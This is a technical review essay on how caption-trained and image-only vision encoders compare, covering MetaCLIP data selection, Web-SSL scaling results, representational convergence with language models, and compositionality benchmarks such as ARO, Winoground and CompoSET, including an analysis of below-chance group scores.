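In *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023), Xu, Xie and colleagues wrote that they believe CLIP succeeded mainly because of its data, not its architecture or training objective. OpenAI never released that data, so they reconstructed the selection method from its short published description and applied it to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. MetaCLIP, an encoder they trained on 400 million of the resulting image-caption pairs, reached 70.8% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 68.3% for OpenAI's encoder of the same size. This shows that the choice of data matters to a caption-trained encoder. But every encoder in the study learned from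 captions, so the study can't separate the effect of the pictures from the effect of their captions. Doing so would require a comparison with an image-only encoder trained on the same pictures at a similar scale.

### The same two billion images

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, part of the Web-SSL project, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two series of vision transformers on 2 billion image-caption pairs from MetaCLIP. Both series had models with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 billion parameters. One series was trained on the images and captions with CLIP's loss. The other, Web-DINO, was trained on only the images, using the method of DINOv2, DINO's successor. Each encoder processed 2 billion images at 224 by 224 pixels.

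They then attached each encoder to the same language model, Llama-3 8B. They trained a connector first, then the connector and the language model together, on a large public set of questions and answers about images. The encoder stayed frozen throughout. The 16 tests fall into four equally weighted groups: general questions, questions that need outside knowledge, questions about text and charts, and "vision-centric" questions about things like depth and the position of objects.

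| Parameters | CLIP, all tests | Web-DINO, all tests | CLIP, text and charts | Web-DINO, text and charts | CLIP, vision-centric | Web-DINO, vision-centric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 | 36.5 | 23.3 | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 | 36.1 | 26.8 | 55.0 | 56.4 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 55.4 | 58.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 59.8 |
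| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 | 35.3 | 31.4 | 55.4 | 61.5 |

CLIP gains about a point as it grows to 3 billion parameters and nothing after that. Web-DINO improves with each increase in size and passes CLIP on average at 5 billion. Its lead comes mostly from the vision-centric questions, since even the largest Web-DINO is 4 points behind CLIP on text and charts.

Web-DINO's steady rise over five model sizes is much better evidence than the exact size at which it overtakes CLIP, which is not very reliable. MMVP, one of the vision-centric tests, favours Web-DINO by design because it consists of pairs of images that DINOv2's vectors distinguish but CLIP's barely do. It accounts for all of Web-DINO's average lead at 5 billion parameters and more than half of it at 7 billion. But MathVista, a test of mathematical questions, favours CLIP by about as much at 5 billion, and CLIP's scores on it go from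 12.7 to 20.1 to 11.8 over the three smallest sizes.

The project also varied the images while keeping the method. Web-DINO encoders trained on ImageNet averaged 46.4 with 1 billion parameters and 46.3 with 5 billion, so extra size brought them nothing. This allows a rough comparison of the two explanations:

- With 1 billion parameters, replacing ImageNet with web images added 2.6 points. Switching from Web-DINO to CLIP, with its captions, added another 3.3.
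- With 5 billion parameters, web images added 6.5 points, and switching to CLIP took away 0.3.

In the large encoders, then, the images mattered far more than the captions. In the smallest one they didn't. (The ImageNet encoders also had a shorter training, 384 million views against 2 billion, so some of the difference comes from that.)

MAE, an image-only method like DINOv2, also improved with size, going from 49.2 to 51.5 between 1 and 5 billion parameters on the same web images. It did better than Web-DINO on text and charts at every size and worse on most other tasks.

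Longer training helped too. After 8 billion views, the largest Web-DINO averaged 55.2, and its score on text and charts rose from 31.4 to 39.4. But its vision-centric score fell from 61.5 to 59.1, and the score of a linear probe that labels image regions fell from 49.1 to 42.1. With the additional training, the encoder seems to have become better at reading but lost some spatial detail.

According to Fan and colleagues, the largest Web-DINO beats a CLIP encoder of the same size on average whenever both have been trained for the same number of image views. But equal views don't mean equal computation, because DINOv2's method runs several crops of every image through two networks. Caption training also hadn't reached its limit after 2 billion views, since a released MetaCLIP encoder trained for 12.8 billion scored 54.8, more than any CLIP encoder in the table. SigLIP, with roughly 400 million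 parameters and 45 billion views, scored 55.4. An image-only encoder needed about seventeen times as many parameters to match that score, though less than a fifth of the views.

### Training on pictures of charts and documents

An encoder can learn to read without any text paired with its training images, which is a little surprising. Fan and colleagues suspected that this was because many web images contain signs, labels or diagrams, while photographs in ImageNet mostly don't. To test this, they used SmolVLM2, a small multimodal language model, to filter the 2 billion images. A light filter kept the 50.3% that contained any readable text, and a heavy filter kept the 1.3% that showed charts, tables or documents.

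They then trained Web-DINO again on each set, with 2 billion parameters and 2 billion image views as before. The heavy filter leaves about 26 million images, so each appeared about 77 times during training.

| Encoder and training images | All tests | Text and charts | ChartQA | OCRBench | TextVQA | DocVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images | 53.0 | 36.1 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 52.6 | 26.0 |
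| Web-DINO, all images | 50.8 | 26.8 | 23.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 19.0 |
| Web-DINO, light filter | 53.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 | 27.3 | 51.3 | 23.0 |
| Web-DINO, heavy filter | 53.7 | 40.4 | 47.5 | 29.4 | 52.8 | 32.0 |

The last four columns make up the text-and-chart score. When trained on all the images, Web-DINO scores 9.3 points below CLIP. Training on the lightly filtered images raises its score by 6.4 points. Training on the heavily filtered images instead raises it by 13.6, which puts Web-DINO 4.3 points ahead of CLIP, with no captions and a small fraction of the images.

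Most of that lead comes from questions about charts (ChartQA), where the encoder trained on heavily filtered images is 14.7 points ahead. It is also 6 points ahead on scanned documents (DocVQA). The two are level on text in ordinary photographs (TextVQA), and CLIP is 3.5 points better on OCRBench, a broad test of reading. So the encoder became very good at the kinds of image it was trained on and roughly caught up with CLIP on the rest.

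Two other details weaken the result. The encoder with 1 billion parameters also improved on text and charts under the heavy filter, from 23.3 to 34.5, but it stayed below the CLIP encoder of the same size, which scored 36.5. The heavy filter also lowered its scores on general and vision-centric questions by more than 4 points each. In addition, the light filter's average of 53.4 probably contains an error. The full results list exactly 31.40 for both ChartQA and MathVista, while the other Web-DINO encoders in this experiment scored between 12 and 18 on MathVista. With a MathVista score in that range, the average would be about 52.4, slightly below CLIP's.

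A bigger problem is that nobody trained CLIP on the filtered images. Charts and documents on the web have captions too, and CLIP might well have improved as much or more if trained on them. The experiment shows that an encoder can learn to read charts without captions, and that the mix of images has a large effect. It doesn't show what captions would add to training on a suitable mix.

### Where language still comes in

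Web-DINO was trained without captions, but its training images had been selected using their captions. MetaCLIP's selection starts from a list of 500,000 terms. The list includes all the entries of WordNet (a dictionary that groups English synonyms), every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, two-word phrases whose words often appear together, and the titles of much-viewed Wikipedia articles. A program keeps an image only if its caption contains at least one of these terms, which removes about half of the English image-caption pairs.

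Next, the program limits the influence of common terms. Only 16,000 of the 500,000 terms account for 94.5% of all matches, so without a limit they would dominate the dataset. In the version with 400 million pairs, the limit is 20,000 per term. If a term has fewer matches than that, the program selects all of its images. If it has more, the program selects each image with a probability of 20,000 divided by the term's number of matches. For "photo", which matched 54 million captions, that probability is 0.04%. If "hoopoe" had 3,000 matches, the program would select all of them, so a picture captioned "photo of a hoopoe" would stay in because it matches "hoopoe". The version with 2.5 billion pairs uses the same method with a limit of 170,000.

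Xu and colleagues measured how much each step helps when the encoder trains on captions. With a small CLIP encoder and a fixed number of training steps, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 57.4% on unselected English pairs, 60.8% after matching against the list, and 65.5% after limiting the common terms. Some of this gain must come from better captions, which don't help an image-only encoder. How much the selection helped Web-DINO is unknown, but a collection with many pictures of subjects such as hoopoes is probably better to learn from than one full of untitled snapshots.

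*DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024) points out that selecting images by their captions overlooks how visual concepts are distributed in the images themselves. It adds a step that groups images by appearance and samples from the groups, which requires no text. Training Web-DINO on images chosen only by this step would show how much it depends on MetaCLIP's list. Fan and colleagues left uncurated images to future work.

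Language played a more direct part in the filtering experiment, because SmolVLM2 is a multimodal language model with a SigLIP encoder. But it only gave a yes or no for each image, and these answers were not part of Web-DINO's training data. An ordinary text detector could probably have made much the same selection.

The tests also depend on language, since each encoder's score comes from a language model trained on millions of questions about images. With the encoder frozen, the language model can learn to interpret the encoder's vectors but can't add information to them. The comparison is fair because the language model was trained the same way for both kinds of encoder.

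Language helped to choose Web-DINO's pictures and to interpret its vectors, but the encoder never learned from a description of a particular picture. An encoder therefore doesn't need captions as a training signal for a language model to make good use of it. The weaker claim that a good collection of images depends on people having described them could still be true.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Web-SSL for the unqualified claim that visual representations do not need language supervision. That seems right about the training signal for encoders with 5 billion parameters or more. But most encoders in use are much smaller, and at 1 billion parameters, encoders trained on captions still scored 3.3 points higher on average and 13 points higher on text and charts.

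### Reading text with few images and with many

These results agree with the matched comparison on 10 million images by Liu and colleagues about where captions help most, though the two studies seem to conflict at first. Captions helped most with reading text in that comparison. In Web-SSL, too, CLIP's lead is largest on text and charts, and Web-DINO takes longest to catch up there.

The two studies differ on documents and charts. The two encoders in the smaller study tied at about 33%, but in the larger study, with 1 billion parameters and 2 billion images, CLIP led Web-DINO by 14 points on ChartQA and 9 on DocVQA. This supports the guess that both encoders in the smaller study scored too low for a difference to show.

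Captions presumably help with reading because they often repeat what is written in the picture, such as the title on a book cover or the name on a shop sign. CLIP's loss trains the encoder to match each picture with its caption, which is easier if the encoder registers the writing. An encoder trained only on images has to learn letters from their recurring shapes, and most photographs contain few letters or none. It needs either many more images or a collection with more writing in it, and Web-SSL found that both work.

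On this view, captions help an encoder reach the same performance with less training. CLIP scored 36.5 on text and charts with 1 billion parameters and 2 billion image views. The largest Web-DINO scored 35.6 after 4 billion views and passed CLIP's score between 4 and 8 billion.

### Do image-only encoders converge with language models?

One explanation for Web-DINO's success is that images and text describe the same world, so a model that learns enough about either will organise things in a similar way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes more generally that as neural networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. If this holds, an encoder trained on enough images alone would acquire much of the structure that captions provide.

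The vectors of an image encoder and a language model have different lengths and unrelated coordinates, so researchers can't compare them number by number. They can compare which items each model treats as alike. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes a set of image-caption pairs and builds two tables, K with the similarity of every image to every other image, and L with the same for the captions. It then calculates how well the tables agree:

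$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KCLC)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(KCKC)\,\operatorname{tr}(LCLC)}}$$

Here C is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr sums a matrix's diagonal. The result is 1 if the centred tables are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In *Do Vision and Language Encoders Represent the World Similarly?*, Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024) applied this to 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions. DINOv2 and a separately trained sentence encoder scored 0.72. The score fell to 0.46 when the researchers shuffled a fifth of the pairs, and to 0.01 when they shuffled all of them. The agreement therefore depended on which caption belonged to which picture.

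The claim that this agreement grows with model size is less well supported. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that wider and deeper networks get higher similarity scores partly for statistical reasons unrelated to shared content. After a correction for this, CKA no longer rose with model size across 204 pairs of vision and language models. Different models still tended to place the same few items closest to a given one, even though their overall layouts were not converging.

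This criticism applies only partly to Web-SSL. Fan and colleagues measured how well their encoders agreed with two Llama models about neighbours among captioned Wikipedia images. Agreement was slightly higher for larger encoders, and the statistical effect could explain some of that increase. The largest increase came from training the same 7-billion-parameter encoder on more images, which left its width and depth unchanged.

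*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) provides the most useful reference points for judging such scores. Taking 1,024 image-caption pairs at a time, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues found each image's ten nearest images according to a vision encoder and its caption's ten nearest captions according to a language model, then calculated the fraction of the ten that matched. Chance would give about 0.01.

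| Models compared | Pairs | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B | Wikipedia images, short noisy captions | 0.143 |
| Image-only encoders and text embedding models | photographs with careful human captions | above 0.3 |
| Two vision encoders, or two language models | Wikipedia | about 0.5 |

With ordinary web captions, an image-only encoder and a language model agree on one or two neighbours out of ten. With good captions, they agree on three or more. Only about 100 dimensions capture most of what they share, while the language models' vectors have between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

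Caption quality also affected how strongly language models' agreement with DINOv3 correlated with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across 21 language models, the correlation was 0.66 with detailed human captions, 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.26 with short synthetic ones. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so their accuracy seems to matter more than their length. Scores on a test of school mathematics did not correlate significantly with agreement.

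*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) gives a reason to expect low scores from poor captions. Any one caption omits much of a scene and adds other details, and a raw score mixes the two effects. With single captions, a sentence encoder of 22 million parameters agreed with vision better than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After a correction for this noise, it scored lower than one family of language models on a set of captioned videos.

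On the well-captioned photographs, the image-only encoders agreed with text embedding models more closely than CLIP's and SigLIP 2's image encoders agreed with their own text encoders, even though those pairs had been trained to match. But the text models also differed, and the ones paired with DINO were much larger than CLIP's text encoder. The result therefore doesn't show that training on images alone brings an image encoder closer to language than training on captions does.

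*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests that agreement between text and vision models depends heavily on the text model. In its tests, agreement with vision was 0.124 for CLIP's text encoder, 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters, and 0.184 for a text model with only 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images. With CLIP's image encoder as the vision model, agreement was 0.230 for the small text model and up to 0.210 for the language models. Captions may therefore still bring an image encoder closer to language, although a fair test would have to hold the training images fixed.

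Agreement about neighbours also doesn't mean that two models use their representations in the same way. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, looked for the direction inside each network that most increases the score of a given word or category, and compared how these directions were arranged in different models. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet labels matched language models on this measure. Those transformers weren't trained on text, but people chose the label categories, so the result is only weak evidence about learning from images alone.

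The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of 14 frozen DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders. The encoders' ordinary vectors scored 0.215 for neighbours shared with 23 language models, on a scale where chance is 0. Their output directions scored 0.140, below the 0.174 for the same networks with random weights and a newly trained classifier, and larger encoders scored lower. CLIP's and SigLIP 2's image encoders also scored low, at 0.13 or less, once the researchers removed what came from the text encoder and the final pooling layer. Training on captions therefore had not produced this kind of agreement in the image encoder either.

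## The view that matching captions teaches a bag of words

An encoder can match most captions to their pictures without representing how the objects and attributes in a picture are combined. "A red cube and a blue sphere" contains the same words as "a blue cube and a red sphere", so telling the two scenes apart requires binding, or representing which attribute belongs to which object. An encoder shows bag-of-words behaviour if it treats a scene or a caption as an unordered set of concepts. Proponents of this view argue that CLIP's loss leads to this behaviour because it rarely rewards anything more. If they are right, more images and captions of the usual kind won't be enough to fix it.

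### The ARO tests

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave the claim its current form in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*. They built ARO (attribution, relation and order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. Two of its four tests use Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with annotated objects, attributes and relations. In both, the model gets a cropped photograph of two objects and must choose between a right caption and a wrong one. The wrong caption in the attribute test swaps the attributes, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". In the relation test it swaps the objects, as in "the grass is eating the horse". The other two tests take captions from COCO and from Flickr30k, a similar dataset. The model must pick the original caption over four versions with the words rearranged.

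| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | Flava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Relations | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 60 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

CLIP's 62% on attributes is the result most relevant to binding, and it is only 12 points better than guessing. The 59% on relations overstates CLIP's performance because it weights all 48 relations equally, though some have only ten cases. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up almost two thirds of the cases. CLIP scored 49% on both, and none of the four models scored above 52% on either.

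Yuksekgonul and colleagues also conclude that models have "little to no preference" for correctly formed sentences. That is true of Flava, but CLIP picked the original caption two to three times as often as chance. CLIP is therefore not a perfect bag of words, at least when the alternative is as garbled as "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair".

BLIP and X-VLM also learned from captions, and both did well on attributes, so training on captions doesn't by itself prevent binding. Unlike CLIP, both models have layers that process the image and text together, and the BLIP tested here had extra training on COCO. The criticism is therefore best read as being about dual encoders and how they learn from captions.

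### Finding the right caption after shuffling

CLIP does well on retrieval, the standard test for such models, even though it is weak at binding. For each image, the model ranks all the captions in the test set by their similarity to it, and scores a point if the top one belongs to that image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspected that retrieval doesn't require any structure, so they repeated the test on COCO after shuffling the words of every caption, and again after cutting every image into nine patches and shuffling those.

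| Top caption correct, COCO (%) | CLIP | BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing shuffled | 50.3 | 81.4 |
| Nouns and adjectives shuffled among themselves | 42.0 | 71.0 |
| All other words shuffled among themselves | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 69.0 |
| Image patches shuffled | 28.4 | 59.4 |

The paper describes the losses as marginal, which is fair for some of the models and milder kinds of shuffling, but not for CLIP, which loses a third of its score when all words are shuffled and over 40% when the image patches are. Still, with all the words in random order, CLIP picks a right caption a third of the time from 25,000 captions, five for each of 5,000 images. This shows how well a model can do on this test with only a list of an image's contents.

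The lost points are harder to interpret. CLIP may have been using the word order, or its text encoder may work poorly on strings of words unlike any in its training data. Cutting up an image also cuts through the objects in it. The second and third rows of the table help a little. Shuffling the nouns and adjectives attaches colours to the wrong things ("green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene"), while shuffling the other words mostly damages the grammar. CLIP lost about as many points from each, so retrieval doesn't seem to depend on binding in particular.

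Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested newer encoders in a more realistic setting. They ran 190 search queries on about a million video frames with seven CLIP-style models and measured how much altering the queries changed the ranking of the frames. Cutting a query down to its nouns or keywords changed the ranking more than shuffling the words did. Replacing words with synonyms or paraphrasing the query changed it a great deal. These results are consistent with a text encoder that responds mainly to which words are present. However, they shuffled only the shortened queries, not full sentences, so their experiment doesn't show how shuffling affects a phrase like "a red cube and a blue sphere".

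### How a list of contents satisfies the loss

CLIP's training objective is a retrieval task within each batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that if a model can do retrieval without using structure, it can also reach a low loss without it. Learning only what a scene contains is then a valid shortcut, and training gives the network no incentive to learn more.

Suppose an encoder represents images and captions only as lists of their contents. An image and a caption would then have a similarity of, say, 0.6 if they contain the same things and 0.1 if they have nothing in common.

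| | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" | "a blue cube and a red sphere" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dog on a beach | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bowl of soup | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The first case omits the last row and column, so the batch has three pairs. With a temperature of 0.1, the right caption for the first image gets a probability of $e^6/(e^6+2e^1) = 403.4/408.9 = 0.987$, and the loss is 0.013. The same holds for the other two images. The loss is almost zero even though the encoder does not represent which of the two objects is red. The encoder could lower the loss further just by spreading its similarities more widely.

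Adding the fourth pair makes the first image equally similar to two captions, so the right one gets a probability of just under one half, and the image's loss rises to 0.70. The same happens to the fourth image, while the other two stay at 0.02, which brings the average to 0.36. Reducing the loss for the two cube pictures below log 2, or 0.69, requires binding, however good the lists are.

If one of CLIP's batches of 32,768 web pairs happened to contain a single pair of captions like the two about cubes, failing to tell them apart would add 2 × 0.69 / 32,768, or about 0.00004, to the average loss. Almost any other improvement would be worth more to the network. (A hard negative is a wrong caption that someone puts into the batch on purpose because it differs only slightly from the right one. That is the remedy Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose.)

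The argument is incomplete, though, because the model also has to match each caption to its image. Suppose a photograph of a red car outside a white house is captioned "a red car", and one of a white car outside a red house is captioned "our new home". The captions share no content, but both pictures contain a car and something red, so an encoder that binds colours to objects would do better on this batch than one that doesn't. Pictures contain much more than their captions mention, so ordinary batches should reward binding more often than the captions alone suggest. It is hard to say how often, and the shuffling experiments can't settle the question.

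The argument also shows only that the shortcut is available, not that CLIP uses it. The researchers' control experiment gives better evidence that it does. They trained CLIP further on COCO with its ordinary loss and no hard negatives. The share of images with a correct top caption rose from 50% to 59%. Accuracy on attributes rose only from 62% to 65%, and accuracy on word order fell from 46% to 36% on COCO and from 59% to 50% on Flickr30k. CLIP got better at matching but worse at picking the properly ordered caption, as one would expect if matching doesn't need word order.

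Yuksekgonul and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Tejankar and colleagues, who replaced the training captions with unordered bags of words and found little harm to zero-shot classification. If an encoder learns nearly as much from a bag of words as from a sentence, sentence structure can't be contributing much. This fits Santurkar and colleagues' result with captions that only listed objects, although both studies mostly tested whether encoders could recognize what was in the picture.

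### Passing the tests without looking

"The grass is eating the horse" is an unlikely caption for any picture. A model can reject it without using the picture, so a high score on ARO may be no evidence of visual understanding.

In *Whispers from the Neighbors*, Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026) gave the captions to GPT-2 large, a text-only language model from 2019, and counted how often it assigned the highest probability to the right caption. They also tested six newer dual encoders, including SigLIP and MetaCLIP, on the same benchmarks, using about half of the cases for attributes and relations.

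| Accuracy (%) | Guessing | GPT-2 large, no image | Six dual encoders, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO | 20 | 97.4 | 31.1 |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 20 | 98.4 | 38.1 |
| Relations | 50 | 59.6 | 49.9 |
| Attributes | 50 | 79.0 | 58.8 |
| SugarCrepe | 50 | 44.4 | 81.4 |

GPT-2 solves the word-order tests almost perfectly without seeing an image, and it also beats the dual encoders on relations and attributes. Vo and colleagues conclude that ARO can't measure whether a model connects text to images. The word-order tests also raise every model's score slightly, because in 18% of cases one of the wrong captions is identical to the right one and a tie counts as correct.

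The objection holds for high scores. A new model that scores 90% on attributes may have learned to bind, or it may have learned that cats crouch and doors don't. But the original finding rests on low scores, so the objection weakens it much less. CLIP did badly even though it could have passed the tests without binding, by rejecting implausible captions. In the relation test, for example, 949 cases use the verb "wearing", and the wrong caption has a garment wearing a person. CLIP got 47% of them right.

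If anything, the 62% score overstates CLIP's ability to bind attributes, because some of its small lead over guessing could come from a text encoder that places common combinations of words closer to images in general, whatever the image shows. The left and right cases don't have this problem, since "the cup is to the left of the plate" is no more plausible than the reverse, and CLIP scores at chance on them.

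### Winoground and SugarCrepe

*Winoground* (2022) prevents blind solutions by design. Each of its 400 items has two photographs and two captions, and the captions contain the same words in a different arrangement. A model gives a similarity to each of the four combinations. To pass the text score, it has to pick the right caption for both images. To pass the image score, it has to pick the right image for both captions. The group score requires all four choices to be right. (The names vary, and *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) uses "text score" and "image score" the other way round.)

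Each caption matches only one of the two images, so a model that picks the more natural-sounding caption for both images gets one wrong and fails the item. Random guessing passes the text and image scores a quarter of the time each, and the group score a sixth of the time.

Dual encoders do badly on Winoground. CLIP's group score is 7.5%, and the best of 22 encoders reaches 15.2%, still below the 16.7% expected from guessing. But several things besides binding make the benchmark difficult. *Why is Winoground Hard?* describes items that depend on non-literal language or on symbolic pictures such as children's drawings. The photographs come from separate searches of a picture agency's collection, so the two images in an item usually differ in setting, style and layout as well as in what the item is meant to test. Any of these differences can raise or lower a similarity score. The benchmark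 also has only 400 items, which is too few of each kind to show much about any one ability.

SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark of 7,511 items, returns to ARO's format of one image with a right and a wrong caption. Its makers used a language model and human checks to produce wrong captions that sound natural. GPT-2 scored 44.4%, slightly worse than guessing, which shows that the wrong captions do sound natural.

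But the captions still differ in a way that is detectable from the text alone. Vo and colleagues chose whichever caption was more similar to an unrelated image's captions, and were right 63% of the time on average. The right captions come from COCO and the wrong ones don't, so the right ones presumably sound more like other COCO captions. A dual encoder that learned what typical photo captions sound like could gain some points without the image, but not nearly enough to explain its 81%.

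A more basic limitation is that SugarCrepe never changes the picture. It can test whether an encoder scores the right caption higher for a given image, but not whether the image vector would change if the colours in the picture were swapped. When a wrong caption replaces or adds a word instead of swapping two, a list of what is in the picture is enough to rule it out. A high score on SugarCrepe is therefore compatible with bag-of-words behaviour.

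### Pictures that differ by one edit

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) keeps Winoground's scoring but makes the two pictures in each item nearly identical. Delisle and Perona began with 80 generated pictures of everyday scenes. They then used an image model to produce an average of about 22 altered versions of each scene, each with a single change, such as a red tin becoming blue. The two captions in an item differ only in the words for that change. The 1,776 items cover 16 kinds of edit, and each item has short, medium and long captions.

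One of the two researchers checked every item and discarded 22% of the attempts. In a sample of 300 of the remaining pairs, they found two with an unintended further change. The two pictures in a pair differ in 8% of their pixels on average, compared with about 97% in Winoground. Each scene has about 21 detectable objects, compared with 5 in Winoground.

None of the 22 dual encoders they tested reached the 16.7% expected from guessing. The best, a large SigLIP 2 encoder, scored 13.9% (margin of error 12.4% to 15.5%), and the worst, a small CLIP encoder, scored 4.4%. Longer captions typically lowered scores by two or three points. At least one multimodal language model did much better on a sample of the items, so they are not impossible.

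The same SigLIP 2 encoder scores 49.5% on BiVLC, a benchmark with the same scoring but separately generated pictures. BiVLC is clearly much easier, and some of the difference in scores must come from extra clues in its pictures, which differ in many ways at once. But Delisle and Perona go too far in concluding that recent progress in dual encoders is probably an artefact of how researchers built the earlier tests, because scores on their own test also tripled between the small CLIP encoder and SigLIP 2.

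Many of the edits don't test binding. The most useful comparison is between edits that change one object's property and edits that swap the properties of two objects.

| Group score (%), guessing 16.7 | CLIP, small | SigLIP 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Change what someone is doing | 7.9 | 48.8 |
| Change the colour of one object | 20.4 | 36.2 |
| Replace one object | 5.9 | 29.7 |
| Change the material of one object | 1.7 | 13.7 |
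| Change the number of objects | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| Move one object | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Exchange the colours of two objects | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Exchange the materials of two objects | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Exchange the positions of two objects | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Changing one colour in a scene changes the list of what it contains, but exchanging two colours does not. The 22 encoders scored between 17.2% and 52.4% when one colour changed, but 21 of them scored 5.8% or less when two colours were exchanged. The exception was DreamLIP, which was trained on unusually detailed captions and scored 18.6%. Every encoder scored higher on single changes than on exchanges, for both colours and materials.

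This is the best evidence so far for the third view, because the pictures are controlled, neither caption is right more often than the other, and the two kinds of edit concern the same attributes in the same scenes. If anything, the comparison understates the difference. A scene with 21 objects often contains something else that is already blue, so even noticing that the tin has turned blue can require some binding.

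### What a score below chance means

Delisle and Perona also conclude from the exchanged colours that encoders "systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess", because the scores are so far below 16.7%. This would be strange, since an encoder that reliably preferred the wrong pairing would have to represent which object is red and then get it backwards. But a group score can fall far below chance without any such preference, as an invented item shows.

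| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.310 | 0.290 |
| Image 2 | 0.305 | 0.295 |

Image 1 belongs with caption 1 and image 2 with caption 2. Each caption is more similar to its own image than to the other image, by 0.310 to 0.305 for caption 1 and 0.295 to 0.290 for caption 2. But caption 1 is more similar than caption 2 to both images, so image 2 is matched with the wrong caption and the item fails. The two correct pairs still have a higher total similarity than the two wrong pairs, 0.605 against 0.595. The encoder's similarities therefore slightly favour the correct pairing, but the item's result doesn't show this because caption 1 scores higher with both images.

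It is possible to separate these influences for any item. Write the four similarities as

$$\begin{pmatrix} m+a+b+c & m-a+b-c \\ m+a-b-c & m-a-b+c \end{pmatrix}$$

with images as rows and captions as columns. Here m is the average, a is the general preference for caption 1 over caption 2, b is the general preference for image 1 over image 2, and c is the preference for the right pairing over the wrong one. In the example, a is 0.0075, b is 0 and c is 0.0025.

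The model matches image 1 to its own caption if a + c is positive, and image 2 to its own caption if c − a is positive. Both matches are right only if c is larger than the absolute value of a. In the same way, the model matches both captions to the right images only if c is larger than the absolute value of b. The item passes if c is larger than both absolute values.

This also explains the chance level. If all four similarities are random, a, b and c are equally likely to be the largest in size. So c is the largest one time in three, and it is positive in half of those cases, which gives one in six. But a real encoder's similarities are not random in this way. If it barely distinguishes the two pairings, c is close to zero, while one caption can still be much more similar to images in general than the other.

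Suppose a and c both follow bell curves around zero, so that the encoder has no preference for either pairing. Suppose also that a is typically nine times as large as c, and that b is negligible. The encoder then passes $\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{9}$ of the items, or 3.5%, which matches SigLIP 2's score for exchanged colours. If b also varied, a smaller ratio of a to c would produce the same score.

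A text encoder that ignored word order completely would give both captions of an exchange the same vector. Both a and c would then be zero, and every comparison between captions would be a tie, which counts as a failure. Delisle and Perona expect a bag-of-words model to score at chance on exchanges, but under their rules a model with this encoder would score 0%.

Several of their own results favour this explanation over a preference for the wrong pairing:

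- Scores are just as low for some edits that exchange nothing. SigLIP 2 passes 0.3% of the items where one object has moved. By the same reasoning it would have to know where the object is and systematically prefer the opposite.
- All 22 encoders do better when a caption has to pick an image than when an image has to pick a caption. The two pictures in an item are nearly identical, so neither has much general advantage over the other and b should be small. The captions can differ more.
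- On What's Up, a test of spatial prepositions, a small CLIP encoder picks "on" for 92% of the pictures where it is right, but "under" for only 22%. For "left of" and "right of" the figures are 91% and 11%. Averaged over all the prepositions, the encoder is right 51% of the time, almost exactly as often as a guesser, yet its group score is 1.2%. Here Delisle and Perona themselves put the low score down to a fixed preference for one preposition, whatever the picture shows.

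Some encoders may still tend to score the wrong pairing above the right one. To test for this, we would need to count how often c is negative, or how often both wrong pairs score higher than both right ones. Neither count can be worked out from the published pass rates. If c were negative for well over half of the colour exchanges, Delisle and Perona would be right.

*Test-Time Matching* (2025) makes a related criticism of benchmarks like Winoground, arguing that the group score "systematically underestimates model capability". It proposes scoring the matching as a whole, so an item like the invented one above would count as correct because the right pairs have the larger sum. This better measures whether the similarities contain any information about the pairing, but it is more lenient, since random guessing gets half of such items right. It also assumes that each image has exactly one matching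 caption. A search engine choosing a caption for image 2 alone can't use that constraint and would choose the wrong one.

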